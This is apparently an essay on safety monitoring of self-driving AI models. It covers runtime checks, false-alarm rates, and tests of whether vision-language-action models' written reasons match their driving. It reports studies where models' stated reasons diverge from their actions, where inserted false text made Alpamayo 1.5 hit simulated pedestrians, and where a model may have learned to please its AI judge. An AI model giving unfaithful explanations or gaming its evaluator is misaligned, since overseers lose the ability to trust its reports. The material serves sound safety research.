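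NVIDIA uses both kinds of check to choose between its reasoning model and the classical stack beside it. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) places safety guardrails and a component labelled "anomalies and uncertainty" between the two systems and the controls. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said in January that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to a simpler system when confidence is low. NVIDIA also surrounds the AI with rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, which are deterministic and so always give the same output for the same input.

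This arrangement gives the simpler system the hardest scenes, because the evaluator's confidence is most likely to be low in unusual situations, which rules handle badly. The arrangement still makes sense if the fallback only has to avoid a collision. It can stay behind the cyclist without working out how to pass her. But in a flooded underpass, or at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, even a harmless response may require more understanding than the fallback has.

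NVIDIA's certificates cover functional safety, so a certified computer can still carry out a bad decision. The operating system under these functions complies with ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's functional safety standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs, while nominal safety concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works as designed.

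Mobileye comes closest to using RSS as published. Its driving system for Volkswagen's driverless ID. Buzz van has an RSS-based driving policy, according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. For other tasks the company uses a scheme called Primary, Guardian, Fallback. A primary component might locate the edge of the lane. The guardian checks whether that answer is valid, and if it isn't, the system uses the fallback's answer instead. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* explains that the aim is for any failure to involve at least two subsystems. Mobileye (2026) reports that in March the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4. The recommendation covers the company's procedures and includes no figure for how often the checks catch a bad path.

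### Traffic law as a rule set

Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* describes a plan to check driving against traffic law as a whole, not just the rule on safe distance. Ignite, a venture of the car supplier Forvia Hella, translates the law into machine-readable rules. Software from Samsung's Oxford Semantic Technologies compares the car's actions with these rules. The partners hope to give manufacturers evidence for European type approval and spare them from coding each country's rules by hand. The product is based on simulation, and the article contains the companies' claims but no test results.

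A program could check a planned path against the Highway Code's 1.5 metres for overtaking a cyclist. It would need only the car's speed, the type of road user and the gap, and it could identify the rule that a path breaks. Much of the law is less precise. A driver may have to cross a solid line to get around a broken-down van, and a duty to drive with reasonable care contains no number. Someone has to decide what such a duty requires in each situation, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did for a few when they turned the duty of care into formulas.

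The partners promise more than a rule check can deliver. Oxford Semantic Technologies' chief executive claims that engineers can see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way, but a rule check shows this only if the rules themselves chose the action. If a network chose it, the check shows only which rules the action satisfied or broke. For example, a path that leaves a cyclist 1.6 metres of room is legal whether the network saw the cyclist or drifted outwards by chance.

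### Signs that the model is out of its depth

Rule checks can catch a problem too late, because if the model has misread the scene, its path may look legal until the cyclist swings out. The other kind of runtime monitor is designed to detect when the model's output has become unreliable. Researchers have four main methods for this, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A common version takes the string of numbers that the network computes for an image and measures how far it lies from the strings for the training images. Engineers then set a threshold, for example a distance that only 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples of what may trigger it, including nightfall, for a model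 trained on daytime images, a loose mounting that shakes the camera, and rain heavier than the designers expected. In the simplest case, which they call covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels don't, as when a cyclist looks different at night.

Some checks measure how far an input is from the training data, on the assumption that the model fails mainly on distant inputs. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps in a model's knowledge with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data. A distance check has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it will probably miss the sign the model failed to learn, because nothing about the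 image is unusual.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. If five networks plan to leave 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 metres beside the cyclist, they agree closely. If they plan 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6 metres, the training data did not determine how much room to leave, and the car should drive cautiously. This check relies on the networks making different mistakes. If human drivers in the recordings often squeezed past cyclists, all five networks may agree on 0.4 metres. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when some networks plan to wait and others plan to pass with plenty of room. Running five large networks in a car also takes a lot of computing power. A model like Alpamayo can instead produce several paths from different random numbers, but those paths come from the same weights and therefore share many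 of the same errors.

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate an error margin that is guaranteed to hold with a chosen probability. Suppose a network predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Engineers run it on 999 scenes that it did not train on, measure how far off each prediction was, and sort the errors. The 950th smallest might be 0.6 metres. In a new scene, the car then assumes that the cyclist could be anywhere within 0.6 metres of the prediction. If the new scene comes from the same mix as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 950. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the network works.

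The guarantee holds only while the mix of scenes stays the same, and the mix changes when the company moves to another city or the seasons change. Even within the same mix, the guarantee is an average over all scenes. If a door opens in 2 per cent of them, the margin can be too small every time a door opens and still be large enough in 95 per cent of scenes. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for scenes with opening doors, but only if they have thought of doors and recorded enough such scenes.

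A learned failure predictor is a second network trained to recognize when the driving model is about to fail. Engineers let the model drive in simulation, mark the seconds before each collision or near miss, and train the predictor to tell them from ordinary driving. The predictor can use the images, the driving model's internal numbers or, in a VLA, changes in the reasoning text. Its advantage is that it predicts failure directly, while the other methods detect unfamiliar situations or uncertainty. It assumes that future failures will resemble those in its training data. Retraining the driving model can undermine this assumption because the new version may fail in new ways, and the predictor then needs retraining too.

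Conditions outside the network can also help to estimate its reliability. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) developed such a method for an object detector in a self-parking car. They began with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind other objects, and traced it back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, combines live measurements of these conditions with evidence about the detector and its data. It outputs the detector's expected performance and the uncertainty of that estimate. Confidence in the detector can therefore fall in fog even if the detector still reports high confidence.

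They also refined the permitted conditions by training decision trees on simulated drives. People can read the resulting rules, but the rules don't always make sense. For one combination of light, visibility and sun angle, the printed rules allow speeds up to 43.79 km/h, and speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain doesn't exceed 1.84 centimetres an hour, but nothing in between. A car in drizzle would be within its limits at 40 and 60 km/h but not at 50. Gaps in the simulated data probably explain this. An engineer can at least notice the problem, which would be harder if a network had learned the same boundary.

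### Why most alarms are false

The same calculation applies to all these monitors. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 leads to a failure, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless scenes. Those rates would look excellent in a research paper. Over a million scenes, they would give the following result.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
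| Failure follows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No failure follows | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94 per cent) are correct. If a scene lasts ten seconds, the car has a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a failure about every 28 hours. A safety driver would soon stop paying attention to the alarms, and a car that braked hard at each one would endanger the traffic behind it. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 harmless scenes. The share of correct alarms also falls as the driving model improves, because there are fewer failures to find among the false alarms.

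One reply is to accumulate evidence over time. The monitor produces a new reading many times a second, so the car can wait for a second alarm before it reacts. An alarm from this monitor is 95 times as likely before a failure as in a harmless scene, so each alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 95. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 105 after one alarm and 1 to 1.1 after two. So 47 per cent of double alarms would be right, and almost 99 per cent of three alarms in a row.

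This calculation assumes that each reading is independent evidence, which is rarely true. An odd shadow that triggers a false alarm is still there a tenth of a second later and triggers another. If half of all false alarms repeat in this way, fewer than 2 per cent of double alarms are right. Readings from different monitors are stronger evidence, provided that the monitors' false alarms have different causes. The car also keeps moving while the system waits for more readings, and at 40 km/h it travels more than 5 metres in half a second.

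A better reply is to match the car's response to the strength of the evidence. An alarm that is right once in about 106 times doesn't justify an emergency stop, but it may justify easing off the accelerator. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 13 metres from 30 km/h. Driving the length of a ten-second scene at the lower speed takes about three seconds longer. It is worth losing three seconds every 17 minutes to shorten the stopping distance by eight metres in 95 per cent of the scenes where the model is about to fail. When the evidence is weaker, the car can just save the recording for an engineer.

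Mobileye's design includes a graded response of this kind, though it comes from a reasoning system rather than an alarm. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that the slow layer never steers or brakes. It can change the planner's priorities so that the car drives more conservatively, avoids overtaking or yields more readily. An instruction not to overtake would have been enough on the street with the vans, and it would have done little harm if the door had turned out to be closed. Mobileye assigns the safety layer to the fast system and states that the slow system's decisions don't affect safety. A wrong hint should then make the ride slower or less smooth without causing a crash.

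### What the checks can't see

A rule check usually relies on the same perception system as the planner. If that system has not detected a cyclist, there is no gap to measure and the path passes. An error in estimated speed can also make the check wrong. In the example with both cars at 20 metres per second, a gap of 41 metres satisfies RSS. If the car ahead is actually travelling at 15 metres per second, the safe distance is 51 metres, and a gap that is ten metres too short passes the check. The parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied has the same weakness. Its emergency brake acts when the object detector detects a nearby obstacle, so the brake depends on the network whose mistakes it should correct.

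Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this and separated errors in sensing from errors in planning. They proposed at least two independent subsystems for detecting any object, and argued that companies can test sensing, but not planning, on recordings. Mobileye follows this division and tests its detectors on driving data from cars with its assistance systems. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye announced that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems so that one could fail without the other. According to NVIDIA, the classical stack beside its model in the Mercedes-Benz CLA adds redundancy in sensing as well as planning.

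Redundancy helps only to the extent that failures are independent. If two systems each miss 1 cyclist in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same cyclist about once in 100 million. But if some condition, such as heavy spray at night, causes both systems to miss the same 1 cyclist in 100,000, they fail together at least a thousand times as often as they would if their misses were independent. A company that claims independence should therefore measure how often both systems fail together, not just multiply their separate failure rates.

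A monitor for unfamiliar inputs has the opposite difficulty. It raises an alarm for many strange but harmless things, such as a pink bus or a cyclist in a carnival costume, even though the model may drive past them perfectly well. It can also stay silent when the model fails on familiar inputs. For example, the model may fail on an ordinary cyclist beside a van because it never learned how much room to leave. No threshold solves this, since a stricter one raises more false alarms and a looser one misses more real failures.

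Even when an alarm is correct, the car still needs a safe way to respond. Stopping works well on a quiet street but is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Suppose the car brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared while another driver follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, they need a gap of 30 metres to avoid a crash, so they hit the car. Under RSS the following driver would be responsible, but people in both cars could still be hurt, perhaps because of a false alarm. A safe fallback therefore has to account for the traffic behind and where the car would stop, which requires more perception and planning and so a more complex controller.

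### Testing whether a warning comes in time

Researchers often score a monitor by how well it separates failures from ordinary scenes in recorded data. A monitor can score almost perfectly and still be useless on the road, because the scoring may count an alarm a tenth of a second before the collision as a success. A proper test has to start from how much time the fallback needs.

On the street with the vans, the car has to slow from 40 km/h to the cyclist's 15 km/h before it reaches her. With the response time and braking used above, it gains 9.5 metres on her while slowing. The alarm must therefore come at least 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise reach her. If it comes only one second before, the car is still going 16 km/h faster than she is when it reaches her.

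Engineers could then let the model drive in closed-loop simulation with the fallback switched off, so that its failures actually happen, and repeat some of the scenes on a track with a dummy cyclist. They would set the alarm threshold beforehand, using other data. The main result would be the share of failures for which the monitor raised an alarm at least 1.4 seconds ahead, reported with the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving. The failures should include kinds that the monitor's developers have never seen. The test also needs enough failures, because a monitor that warns in time before all of 60 could still have a true miss rate as high as 5 per cent.

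Afterwards the engineers would switch the fallback on and run the same scenes, along with many hours of ordinary traffic. This would show how many collisions the monitor prevents and how many its unnecessary braking causes. They should also test a car that has no monitor but always drives slightly slower, so that it loses as much time as the monitored car. If it avoids just as many collisions, the monitor's alarms provide no more safety than driving slower does.

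## Whether the explanations given are the real causes

Supporters of readable concepts and of written reasons expect an explanation to show why the car moved as it did, but people who rely on tests or independent checks doubt that it does. Experiments can settle this for a particular model by removing the stated cause and checking whether the car's movement changes as the explanation implies.

Suppose the car on the street with the vans hangs back, and the model gives the cyclist as the reason. An engineer removes her from the scene, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. If she was the reason, the car should now pass the vans at normal speed. The engineer then puts her back and removes a van parked across the street, which the explanation does not mention. This time the path should stay almost the same. If f(s) is the path the model plans in scene s, and s − c is the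 same scene without object c, the effect of c is

E(c) = distance between f(s) and f(s − c)

An explanation is faithful if it includes the objects with a large E, omits those with a small E, and implies the right direction of change. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it compares what the model did with what it would have done in a scene that never occurred. CW-Net's design guarantees that its concept scores affect what the model does, but not that the things those scores are named after do.

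Removing one object at a time misses causes that are each sufficient on their own. If the cyclist and a red light would each make the car slow down, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time, so that both show up as causes. But this can miss causes that only work together. For example, a van door that opens slightly matters mainly because a cyclist is beside it, and may hardly change the car's path on an otherwise empty street.

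### Saliency and attention maps

Engineers often explain a trained network with a saliency map. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest values. This can miss an object whose removal would change the output. Suppose a network brakes with strength b = min(1, 2e), where e is its evidence for a cyclist on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 0.9 the network brakes fully, and a slightly higher or lower e makes no difference. The map is therefore blank where the cyclist is, although removing her would reduce e to 0 and the braking from 1 to 0. Other versions black out parts of the image and measure how the output changes, but the network may then be reacting to the black patch, which is unlike anything in its training data.

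Attention maps display weights that the network itself uses, but these weights alone do not show how much each object mattered. Many current models are transformers, which split a scene into tokens and mix information between them in many layers. In each mixing step, the network computes a weight wᵢ for every token, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the sum Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information in token i. A token's contribution therefore depends on vᵢ as well as its weight. A van with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0 adds nothing, while a cyclist with a weight of 0.1 and a value of −5 adds −0.5. A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one mixed in.

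Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with the effect of removing objects. They used PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a list of objects, so they could delete an object without editing images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. High attention picked out the relevant objects well on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but less accurately on multi-lane roads and at junctions. None of their three ways of combining the attention weights found every relevant object, and settings that missed fewer relevant objects flagged more irrelevant ones. The weights from the last layer alone, which researchers often use, did worst.

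PlanT's plan changes a little when the same objects are listed in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set the thresholds high so that 99 per cent of these meaningless changes fall below them. As a result, an object that slows the car from 40 to 34 km/h counts as irrelevant, and some of attention's supposed false alarms may have been relevant objects. Attention's misses are clearer errors, because each missed object changed the plan considerably.

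Earlier studies of PlanT had found attention more reliable, but they did not test whether the objects with high attention influenced PlanT's own plan. One study gave a simple rule-based driver only the object with the highest attention and checked whether the driver avoided collisions. That test shows that attention can be used to find an object that matters for safety. Another study compared attention with what human annotators considered dangerous.

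### Removing objects from photographs

To test a model that takes in camera images, the tester has to edit the images. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. The researchers chose 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore and had an image generator remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background, which produced 3,062 edited images. They ran Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's later name for Alpamayo-R1, on each one and measured how far its average path moved.

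The average effects by object type are mostly sensible. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46, a bicycle by 0.40 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had more than three times the effect of green ones. Some individual results were strange. In one scene a tennis racket had the largest effect, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had a larger effect than one who was stepping into the car's path.

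These oddities could mean that the model responds to irrelevant things, but chance could also explain them. When the team repeated the runs with different random starts, only 5.7 per cent of objects kept their exact rank, and about 40 per cent of the top three objects in a scene stayed in the top three. Panda and colleagues infer that the model relies on the scene as a whole and seldom on a single object, but the ranking may also be noisy. To tell the difference, they could have measured the effects of rerunning the unedited image many times and of editing a patch of empty road, then counted only effects larger than both.

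The same doubt applies to the finding that 49.3 per cent of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's. If the edits shifted the path at random, the figure would also be near 50 per cent. The model was also given a single still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked out, whereas it normally receives video. The averages for buses or traffic lights are therefore better evidence than the ranking in any one scene.

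Panda and colleagues also examined the point in the model where the language part passes its output to the part that draws the path. In about 17 per cent of object removals, the final token at this point barely changed but the path changed. The removed object must have influenced the path by another route, such as the action expert's direct access to the image results.

### Braking on a cue that accompanies braking

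Removal tests can reveal causal confusion, in which a model learns to act on something that merely accompanies the right action. Suppose the training images show a dashboard lamp that lights up when the car brakes. The recording has 10,000 images, taken at ten per second. The human driver brakes 50 times for two seconds each, so she is braking in 1,000 images. The lamp responds one image late.

The rule "brake if the lamp is on" gets the first image of each braking wrong, because the lamp is still off, and the first image after braking ends, because the lamp is still on. It makes 100 errors in 10,000 images, so it is 99 per cent correct. A rule based on cyclists, doors and traffic lights might be only 97 per cent correct, since the same driver brakes a little earlier on some days than on others. Training only rewards matching the driver, so it favours the lamp rule.

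A model that has learned to brake only when the brake lamp is lit will never brake on the road, because the lamp stays off until the car brakes. An open-loop test would not reveal the fault, because the human driver in the recording turns the lamp on by braking. A written explanation might not reveal it either. A model trained on annotators' reasons could write that it is slowing for a cyclist, since cyclists often appear in scenes where people brake. If an engineer removed the cyclist from the scene and left the lamp lit, the model would still brake, but it would stop braking if she masked the lamp.

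Masking the dashboard fixes only this case. Many models, including Alpamayo, receive a record of the car's recent motion, which contains much the same information, because a car that has been slowing down for half a second will usually keep slowing down. Panda and colleagues cite research going back to 2019 on driving models that depend on such cues.

### Comparing the text with the scene and the path

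Comparing a written explanation with the scene shows whether the model perceived the street correctly, but not whether the explanation gives the real cause of the car's action. Suppose a network mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian, brakes, and writes that it is braking for a pedestrian. The explanation fails the check even though it correctly reports why the car braked. An explanation that names a cyclist who is really there would pass, even if the cyclist had no effect on the braking.

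Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, mostly made this kind of comparison. They ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes. A program searched the 300 texts for keywords and compared the objects it found with automatic labels of the scene. In the 282 runs with usable labels, the object score was 35.3 per cent, and the stated action fitted the path in 49.6 per cent. The study's best-known result, an overall fidelity of 42.5 per cent, is the average of these two numbers.

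The score for objects divides the number of correctly named objects by the number of all objects that were named or counted as relevant. If the text names only the vehicle ahead, and the labels also contain a person on the pavement and a car in the next lane, it scores one third, even if the vehicle ahead was the only cause. This puts Alpamayo at a disadvantage, because NVIDIA trains it to write one sentence about whatever decided the manoeuvre. The same problem affects the 94 missed pedestrians that Mayumu and colleagues report. Anyone within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side counted as relevant, so leaving out someone on the pavement behind the car was a miss. The figure of 94 also counts runs rather than separate scenes. By contrast, the model invented objects in only 8.9 per cent of runs, and when it mentioned a vehicle ahead, there was one 98.1 per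 cent of the time.

Mayumu and colleagues also compared the text with the path without using the labels. The mean consistency was 48.3 per cent. When the action in the text was a stop, the path contained one in 62.1 per cent of cases. The rate was 69.0 per cent for slowing down and 100 per cent for both keeping the lane and moving over slightly. All four rates are above the mean, so other actions, or texts in which the program detected no action, must have lowered it.

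The rule for a stop was also strict, requiring the planned speed to fall below half a metre per second by the end of the path. Alpamayo's path covers only 6.4 seconds, while a car braking gently from 40 km/h, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs 7.4 seconds to stop. Part of the mismatch is still probably real, since NVIDIA also found frequent contradictions in its own agreement check.

In their last test, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. Both the text and the path changed in 83.4 per cent of 265 runs, and they call this response faithful. But in 88 of the 100 scenes, the text also varied between runs that differed only in the random seed, so a change in the text after blurring is weak evidence of faithfulness. In 14.3 per cent of runs the path changed and the text did not, which they call a silent failure. Some of these cases may be harmless,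 because a car can leave a cyclist 20 centimetres more room for the same reason as before.

The study shows that a reader can't rely on the text to list what is in the street or to predict whether the car will stop. It doesn't establish that the stated causes are false, since nobody removed a stated cause to see what would happen.

### Editing the text and watching the path

Two other teams changed the text itself. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and a research model called ORION in the CARLA driving simulator. They replaced each model's text with their own and kept everything else the same. As a check, they first fed each model its own text, and the path did not change at all.

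ORION's text and actions agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance, which by itself would make it seem the most faithful of the three. Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by 44 centimetres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 43 centimetres, and the single word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened it by 85 centimetres.

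So ORION's path depends on the text but not on its meaning. Like the dashboard lamp, the word seems to have become a signal through an accidental pattern in the training data. Text and action agree because both depend on the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the empty road, a text about a stopped car shortened the planned distance for the next two seconds by 39 centimetres, one about a pedestrian shortened it by 35, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 8. The effect builds up as the car drives, and after 5.9 seconds the text about a stopped car had reduced the distance travelled by 20 metres. Alpamayo-R1 has the same structure but was not trained with reinforcement learning, and its responses were a third to a fifth as strong. NVIDIA's reward for agreement between text and path may therefore have increased the text's influence on the path, although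 version 1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data.

When a driving model's text influences the car's path, an error in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car. They conclude that a closer link between text and path makes explanations more faithful but also makes errors in the text more dangerous. Four trials per case show that such crashes can happen, but are too few to estimate how often.

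NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, so the simulator's images differed from its training data, and the model may have relied on the text more than it would on a real street. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect sizes they measured as an upper limit and invite the developers to repeat the test on suitable data.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed this objection in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by testing the Alpamayo models on 349 events from NVIDIA's own driving data. Any change of wording can alter a network's output, so for each text they measured how far a paraphrase moved the path and subtracted this from the effect of the real edit. The table gives the remaining average movement in metres. Its last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

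| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION (other driving data) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, another research model, the presence of a text matters more than what it says about driving. In Alpamayo 1.5, the content matters, but deleting the text has little effect. This agrees with the results from the simulator, although Nguyen and colleagues call the link between text and driving in Alpamayo 1.5 strong and Manalu and colleagues call it weak. They disagree mostly about what to compare the effect with. Rewriting the decision moved the path only 19.5 per cent as much as blanking every camera did, but few things could disturb a driving model more than losing all its cameras. The end of the path still moved by about two metres,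 enough to decide whether a car stops before a cyclist or beside her.

Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. For Alpamayo-R1, the path matched in 59 of 121 scenes. Both rates are close to chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set and 66 of 74 on the other. However, Mayumu and colleagues had found perfect consistency for Alpamayo-R1 on slight moves to the side.

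Both results may partly reflect how they were measured. The rules that Mayumu and colleagues list cover stops, slowing and turns but not slight moves, so 100 per cent might only mean that nothing could count as a contradiction. Manalu and colleagues judged whether the car went left or right by where its path ended, 6.4 seconds ahead. A car that moves left around a parked van is often back in the middle of its lane by then, and on a right-hand bend it ends up to the right even if it moved left around the van. AutoVLA's left and right endpoints were seven metres apart, which suggests that its texts were often about turning at junctions, where the end of the path is a good guide. A fairer test for Alpamayo would measure the car's position relative to the lane as it passes the van.

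The team also edited the images to erase the object mentioned in each text, in 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 164 for Alpamayo-R1. People corrected the object outlines and discarded poor edits. In every case, the new text no longer mentioned the object. This is good evidence that the texts depend on the camera images, but it doesn't show that the path depends on the same object. In some examples, the text changed while the path stayed nearly the same.

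None of these edits changed only the stated reason. The rewritten texts also changed the manoeuvre, for instance from moving left to moving right, and the texts about a stopped car were written to make the model brake. The word "slow" may affect how Alpamayo 1.5 drives while the words after "because" have no effect. The model could then write "slow down for the cyclist" because of the narrow road, and brake because it had written "slow down". In that case, the text would help cause the braking but give the wrong reason for it.

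Asking a model what it would do in a different scene can't replace changing the scene and observing what it does. One prompt in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a parked truck drifting half a lane towards the car and asks whether the car could have carried on without steering, and which path it would have taken. The answers can show whether the model reasons sensibly about an imagined truck, but not what it would do if the truck appeared in its cameras.

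### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reports

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. One of the researchers works at NVIDIA Research.

Researchers compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two explanations for each sample differed and whether each one fitted the scene. After training, the paths were often better even where the explanations were no better or had become worse. The model had evidently learned some of its driving without improving its explanations. Because the 200 samples were spread over several categories and only one annotator is mentioned, the researchers reasonably call the link between explanations and driving inconclusive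 rather than absent.

Their strictest definition requires the action to depend on the scene only through the text. If someone changes the written decision from keeping the lane to turning right, the car must turn right, whatever the images show. No model with a direct connection from the images to the path can meet this standard, and a car probably shouldn't, because the planner needs details that a short sentence can't contain, such as the exact position of a cyclist's handlebars. A driver who says she slowed down for a cyclist is telling the truth, even though she responded to much more than those words describe. An engineer only needs the named cause to have had the effect that the text implies.

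Because the strict version is impractical to train for, Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check whether each step is consistent with the one before, from the scene through the justification to the path. They used its judgements as a reward when training their own driving model. After this training, 61.4 per cent of the answers on about 20,000 scenes from Germany were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent after training on path accuracy alone, but the path error was about 4 per cent higher. Google's Gemini supplied the labels for training the checker and also judged the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. In a check on 100 texts, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators in most cases, though less reliably on whether the justification followed from the scene. Foutter and colleagues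 also note that a perfectly consistent text can still fail to describe the computation that produced the path.

Their last test most resembles the example of the street with the vans. They had Gemini add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes and judge whether both the text and the path were appropriate. Their model succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 per cent, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes against three, which is weak evidence that their model is better. The low scores of all the models are more informative, although they may be partly due to the models not having seen computer-generated images in training. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down.

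### A changed reason as an alarm

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if its text tends to change when the driving goes wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at NVIDIA, tested this in *Lost in Fog* (2026) with Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenarios. They ran each scenario with clean images and again under each of eight disturbances: four strengths of sensor noise, darkness, glare, light fog and heavy fog. This gave 15,968 pairs of clean and disturbed runs. They kept the random seed fixed so that the text could not vary by chance within a pair, and they counted any change in wording.

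The text changed in 34 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the path deviated from the undisturbed path by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres measured when the text stayed the same. These figures combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path rather than giving a distance on the road. The formula squares each gap, adds up the squares and takes the root, so a constant gap of 2.7 metres gives 21.8 and one of about half a metre gives 4.1. This doesn't affect the ratio of 5.3. However, a constant gap of 63 centimetres already gives 5 metres, so the paper's comment that deviations above 5 metres are enough to cross several motorway lanes doesn't follow. The mean error against the human driver's path rose by 30 centimetres at most.

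Priyadershi and Frtunikj state that the link between the text and the path is a correlation, since fog can make each worse separately. When they stopped the model from writing, its path error rose by about 0.3 metres on average. This suggests that the text helps, but the model always writes before it plans, so the interruption itself may also have raised the error, as they partly acknowledge.

Treating a change in the text as an alarm caught 65 per cent of the bad paths (those above the 5-metre threshold) and gave a false alarm for 10 per cent of the good ones. Of the alarms, 83 per cent were right, but only because the disturbances pushed about 44 per cent of all paths over the threshold. If 1 path in 100 were bad, as might happen in better conditions, the same alarm would be right 6 per cent of the time. The alarm worked worst in the heaviest noise, where it missed more than a third of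 the bad paths and gave a false alarm for 27 per cent of the good ones, while the model's text still described the lane as clear as confidently as before.

A car in fog has no clean image of the same scene for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the texts from one moment to the next, or training a small network to predict trouble from the text. Comparing texts over time needs care, because Mayumu and colleagues found that the text often changes when only the random seed does. A car could use either method without anyone knowing whether the stated reasons were true, provided the method passed the same timing test as any other runtime monitor.

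### An experiment for one deployed model

To determine whether a model's stated reasons are the real causes of its driving, outside testers would need the exact version that drives the car, recordings from all the car's sensors and a way to run the model on those recordings. In a production car with NVIDIA's technology, that version is the compact model on board, not the large model used to train it.

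The testers would randomly sample 1,000 recorded moments in which the car slowed down or moved over and the text gave one removable object as the reason. They would add several hundred moments with cyclists beside parked vehicles, where a false reason could do the most harm. Before running any tests, they would write down how the car should respond to changes in the scene if the stated reason is the real one. They would then make four changes to each scene.

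| Change | Expected result if "slowing down for the cyclist" is true |
|---|---|
| Remove the cyclist from every sensor and every frame, and let the model write a new text | The car no longer slows down |
| Remove an object of similar size and distance that the text does not mention | The path stays the same |
| Edit an equally large patch of empty road | The path stays the same |
| Keep the images and the words "slow down", but replace the cyclist with the narrow road as the reason | The path changes only if the stated reason itself affects the driving |

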